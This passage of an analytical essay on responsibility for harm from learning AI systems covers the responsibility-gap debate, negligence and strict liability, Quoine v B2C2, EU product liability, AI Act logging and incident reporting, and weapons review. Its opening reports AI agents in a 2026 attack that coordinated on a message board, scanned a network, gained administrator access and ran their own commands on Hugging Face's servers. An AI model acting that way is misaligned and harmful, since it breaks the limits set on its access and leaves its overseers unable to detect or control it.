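OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board at the time, or how significant the communication between agents was.

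Hindsight can make a warning seem clearer than it was. Suppose a company receives 200 alerts like the one on June 27, and only one comes before a serious attack. After the attack, people will notice that alert and forget the other 199, but when it arrived, there was only a 0.5% chance that it meant serious trouble. That may still have been enough to act on. As with human checks, a pause that costs $10,000 is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing an attack that would cost $10 million.

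The signals also differ in how much hindsight a reader needs to see their importance. An agent's note asking for a file looks harmless unless the reader knows what came later. By June 27, staff knew that agents were communicating and scanning the network, but not how serious this was. The administrator-level break-in they found on July 5 was serious by any standard, and it came six days before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

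## Who is responsible for behaviour that no one could foresee?

Investigators may establish what a system did and still find nobody who could have foreseen it. The question of who is responsible can then mean who deserves blame, who has to explain what happened, or who has to pay for the damage. Much of the disagreement about responsibility for what learning machines do comes from treating these as one question.

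### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences. If it doesn't, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a learning machine, nobody can write the manual. The argument runs roughly as follows:

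1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what these machines will do in particular situations.
4. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for what the machines do in those situations.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. In both cases, the maker can reply that the learning method was sound and that the machine changed after the sale. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't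 fill.

Unlike these machines, most current models don't keep learning in use, so their makers can't blame a model's behaviour on changes after the sale. The third premise still applies, though, because models that don't change can also be unpredictable.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The weakest premise is probably that control requires prediction. The owner of a dog that bites can't predict whom it will bite next, but can put up a fence. Similarly, an operator who can't predict an agent's next action can still take away its delete command. People can therefore be responsible for failing to limit a machine even if they couldn't predict its particular actions.

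Matthias considers one reply of this sort in a footnote. A maker may know that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias answers that a statistic doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. This seems to dismiss the statistic too quickly, because knowing the rate of harm can be enough to make someone responsible. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, knowing there is a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. If the car does hit one, we blame the driver, even though the driver could not have said which child it would be and had good reason to expect to hit none.

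Courts often reason in a similar way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

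Foreseeability is hard to judge because it depends on how broadly the harm is described. Any chatbot company can foresee that its product will sometimes give bad advice, but that description covers almost everything that could go wrong. By contrast, hardly anyone would have foreseen that training on insecure code would cause emergent misalignment. What counts as foreseeable also changes as knowledge spreads, so a developer who repeats that training today can't plead the same ignorance.

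### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that Matthias treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. People decide whether to fund, sell and permit a machine that nobody understands, and they can accept the machine and still require someone to answer for what it does. Johnson concludes that any responsibility gap that arises will result from human choices.

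Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability, a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Designers, manufacturers and users can each be accountable for their own part. Johnson describes critics who reject the premise that responsibility requires control. Santoro and colleagues point out that the law already makes people answer for outcomes they couldn't control. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products.

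Matthias anticipates some of this in another footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. That reply is weaker when a company releases a careless agent to beat a competitor, because the company could have waited.

A harder case is a hospital that adopts a diagnostic system because it misses two cancers in 1,000 where doctors miss five. The hospital tests it properly and warns its patients, but one dies after an error nobody could have foreseen. The hospital chose to use the system, so it can explain that choice and pay compensation. It is much harder to say anyone deserves blame, since relying on doctors would have led to more deaths.

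There may well be no one to blame for some of what learning machines do, but this was already true of some accidents with other machines. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost.

### One gap, several gaps or none

Some philosophers doubt that there is a special problem. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that responsibility covers many practices, which people can adapt to new machines. Peter Königs (2022) argues more cautiously that it is unclear when such gaps occur, and that people who believe in them also need to explain why a gap would be bad.

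A legislature can make a company pay for harm whether or not it deserves blame, which would preserve much of the company's incentive to take care. This weakens one objection to Königs, that companies will be less careful if nobody can be blamed. A victim may still want someone to admit a wrong, but if nobody did wrong, it isn't obvious that anyone should.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias's gap is at least four connected problems. The examples below apply their division to a hospital's diagnostic system.

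| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A patient dies although everyone took proper care |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their conduct to those it affected | A doctor can't tell a patient why it was right to follow the system |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain its decisions to citizens | A health authority can't say why the system gives some patients low priority |
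| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The engineers leave safety to the hospital, and the hospital leaves it to the engineers |

This division makes it easier to see what a remedy can do. Compensation, for example, can pay for a patient's treatment but doesn't help a doctor explain a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that gaps can arise with machines that don't learn. They criticise both those who consider the problem insoluble and those who expect a single technical or legal tool to solve it. They propose designing systems, including the organisations around them, so that people keep meaningful control.

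### Negligence and strict liability

Courts deciding who should pay may find that the defendant did not know beforehand what the system would do, or that the victim cannot prove afterwards what it did. The rules on fault deal with the defendant's lack of knowledge.

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

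B < p · L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an agent that sorts people's photographs destroys a collection once in 10,000 jobs, causing a loss of $20,000. The expected loss is $2 per job, and a backup would cost $0.50. A company that knew this rate would be negligent if it made no backup. But if the best estimate anyone could have made was one in a million, the expected loss would have seemed to be only $0.02, so skipping the backup would have been reasonable and the customer would bear the loss.

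Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was. It loses $2 per job on average whether or not it knows the true rate, so it has a reason to find out the rate and to buy the backup. This is a good reason to prefer strict liability when the maker is much better able than the victim to study the system. But the company also pays when no precaution would have worked, and it may withdraw a product that prevents more harm than it causes.

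### When the programmer's knowledge decides a case

The law sometimes depends on what someone actually knew, which is hard to apply when software acts by itself. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies automatically on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine left its exchange without outside market prices. Quoine's software then closed two customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

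Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 knew it. Since no person at B2C2 had agreed to the individual trades, the court looked at what its programmer knew between writing the program and the moment of the trades. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin in case the program lacked market data, without expecting to exploit a buyer's mistake. The majority therefore held that Quoine had broken its contract. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen the error at once.

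The majority's approach is hard to apply to a trained model. B2C2's program was deterministic, and a person had chosen the number 10 for a reason that a court could examine. If a model had learned to quote the same price, no one might have made such a choice, so a court would learn little about the trade from what the programmer knew. Mance's approach avoids this problem, but it makes contracts less certain because a trade may be undone when someone looks at it later.

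### The EU's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

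The European Union addresses Matthias's problem almost directly in the recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules. It says that if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, the manufacturer should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Matthias's robot dog is a good example, since parents are entitled to expect that a toy won't learn to run into children.

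The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and sues the manufacturer.

1. The pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form.
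2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries.
3. If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the pedestrian has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of these the pedestrian couldn't prove.
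5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult. The pedestrian doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even how its features make the case hard to prove. This rule is sensible because even researchers with full access to a model often can't explain a single output reliably.

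A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Countries can exclude this defence for some types of product.

How much the defence protects AI companies will depend on how courts describe a defect. A court could say the defect is that the robot mistakes one particular striped coat for a road marking, which perhaps nobody could have found before the accident. Or it could describe the defect more broadly, as a failure to slow down when the camera shows something unfamiliar, which any competent engineer could have found. Courts have yet to rule on this. The broader description seems fairer to victims, but if courts took it too far, the defence would never apply to a trained model.

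Many losses also fall outside the Directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the executive in Matthias's lift would get nothing. In a more recent example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Only natural persons can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't do so after the July 2026 attack.

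The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act regulates companies and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation, so it can't replace liability rules.

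### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act is useful for preserving evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. If a manufacturer leaves out logging equipment required by law, its product is also presumed to be defective.

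The duty to keep logs doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, companies will have to keep logs for a minimum of only six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore lawfully delete a log before the victim's lawyer asks for it, unless another law requires the company to keep it longer.

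Article 73, *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They have to do so as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. According to the law firm Freshfields, the organisation using the system has to report instead if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

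Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to report under Article 73 before December 2027. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Time allowed for a report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or harm to critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect before December 2027 |
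| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Short deadlines help authorities warn others, but they leave little time to find a cause, which can take many months, as it did after the Tempe crash. A report after 72 hours can usually describe the harm and what the company has done to stop it, but authorities should treat any explanation in it as provisional. A developer also can't report an incident until it connects the incident with its own system, which OpenAI did not do at first after the attack on Hugging Face.

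### Reviewing weapons before use

Before using a new weapon, countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The treaty also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target.

Lawyers disagree about whether a system that nobody can explain could pass such a review. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough. A system that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the soldier detector that relied on camouflage jackets, may later make a disastrous mistake.

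On a strict view, this possibility makes it unlawful to let an unexplainable system select targets. Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree instead, and to set thresholds according to what the system does and how much harm a mistake would cause. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require complete confidence, which no test can provide. Boothby points out that human soldiers also make mistakes, but that people can usually understand these mistakes and learn from them.

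The more flexible view works only if the tests match the conditions of use. Reviewers consider the circumstances in which a country intends to use a weapon, and any change in those circumstances requires new legal advice. For a learned system, a new kind of terrain or clothing could be a significant change even if the mission stays the same. Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make the system perform badly, and to test for all of them. Such a list can't include inputs that nobody has thought of, so a reviewer who took this literally would have to reject every large trained model.

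Boothby notes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their country issues are lawful when used within the limits set by the review. A commander who keeps to those limits would be hard to blame if the system attacked civilians for a reason nobody foresaw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no human can be responsible for what they do. On Johnson's view, the officials who approved the weapon would still have to explain why they considered the evidence sufficient.
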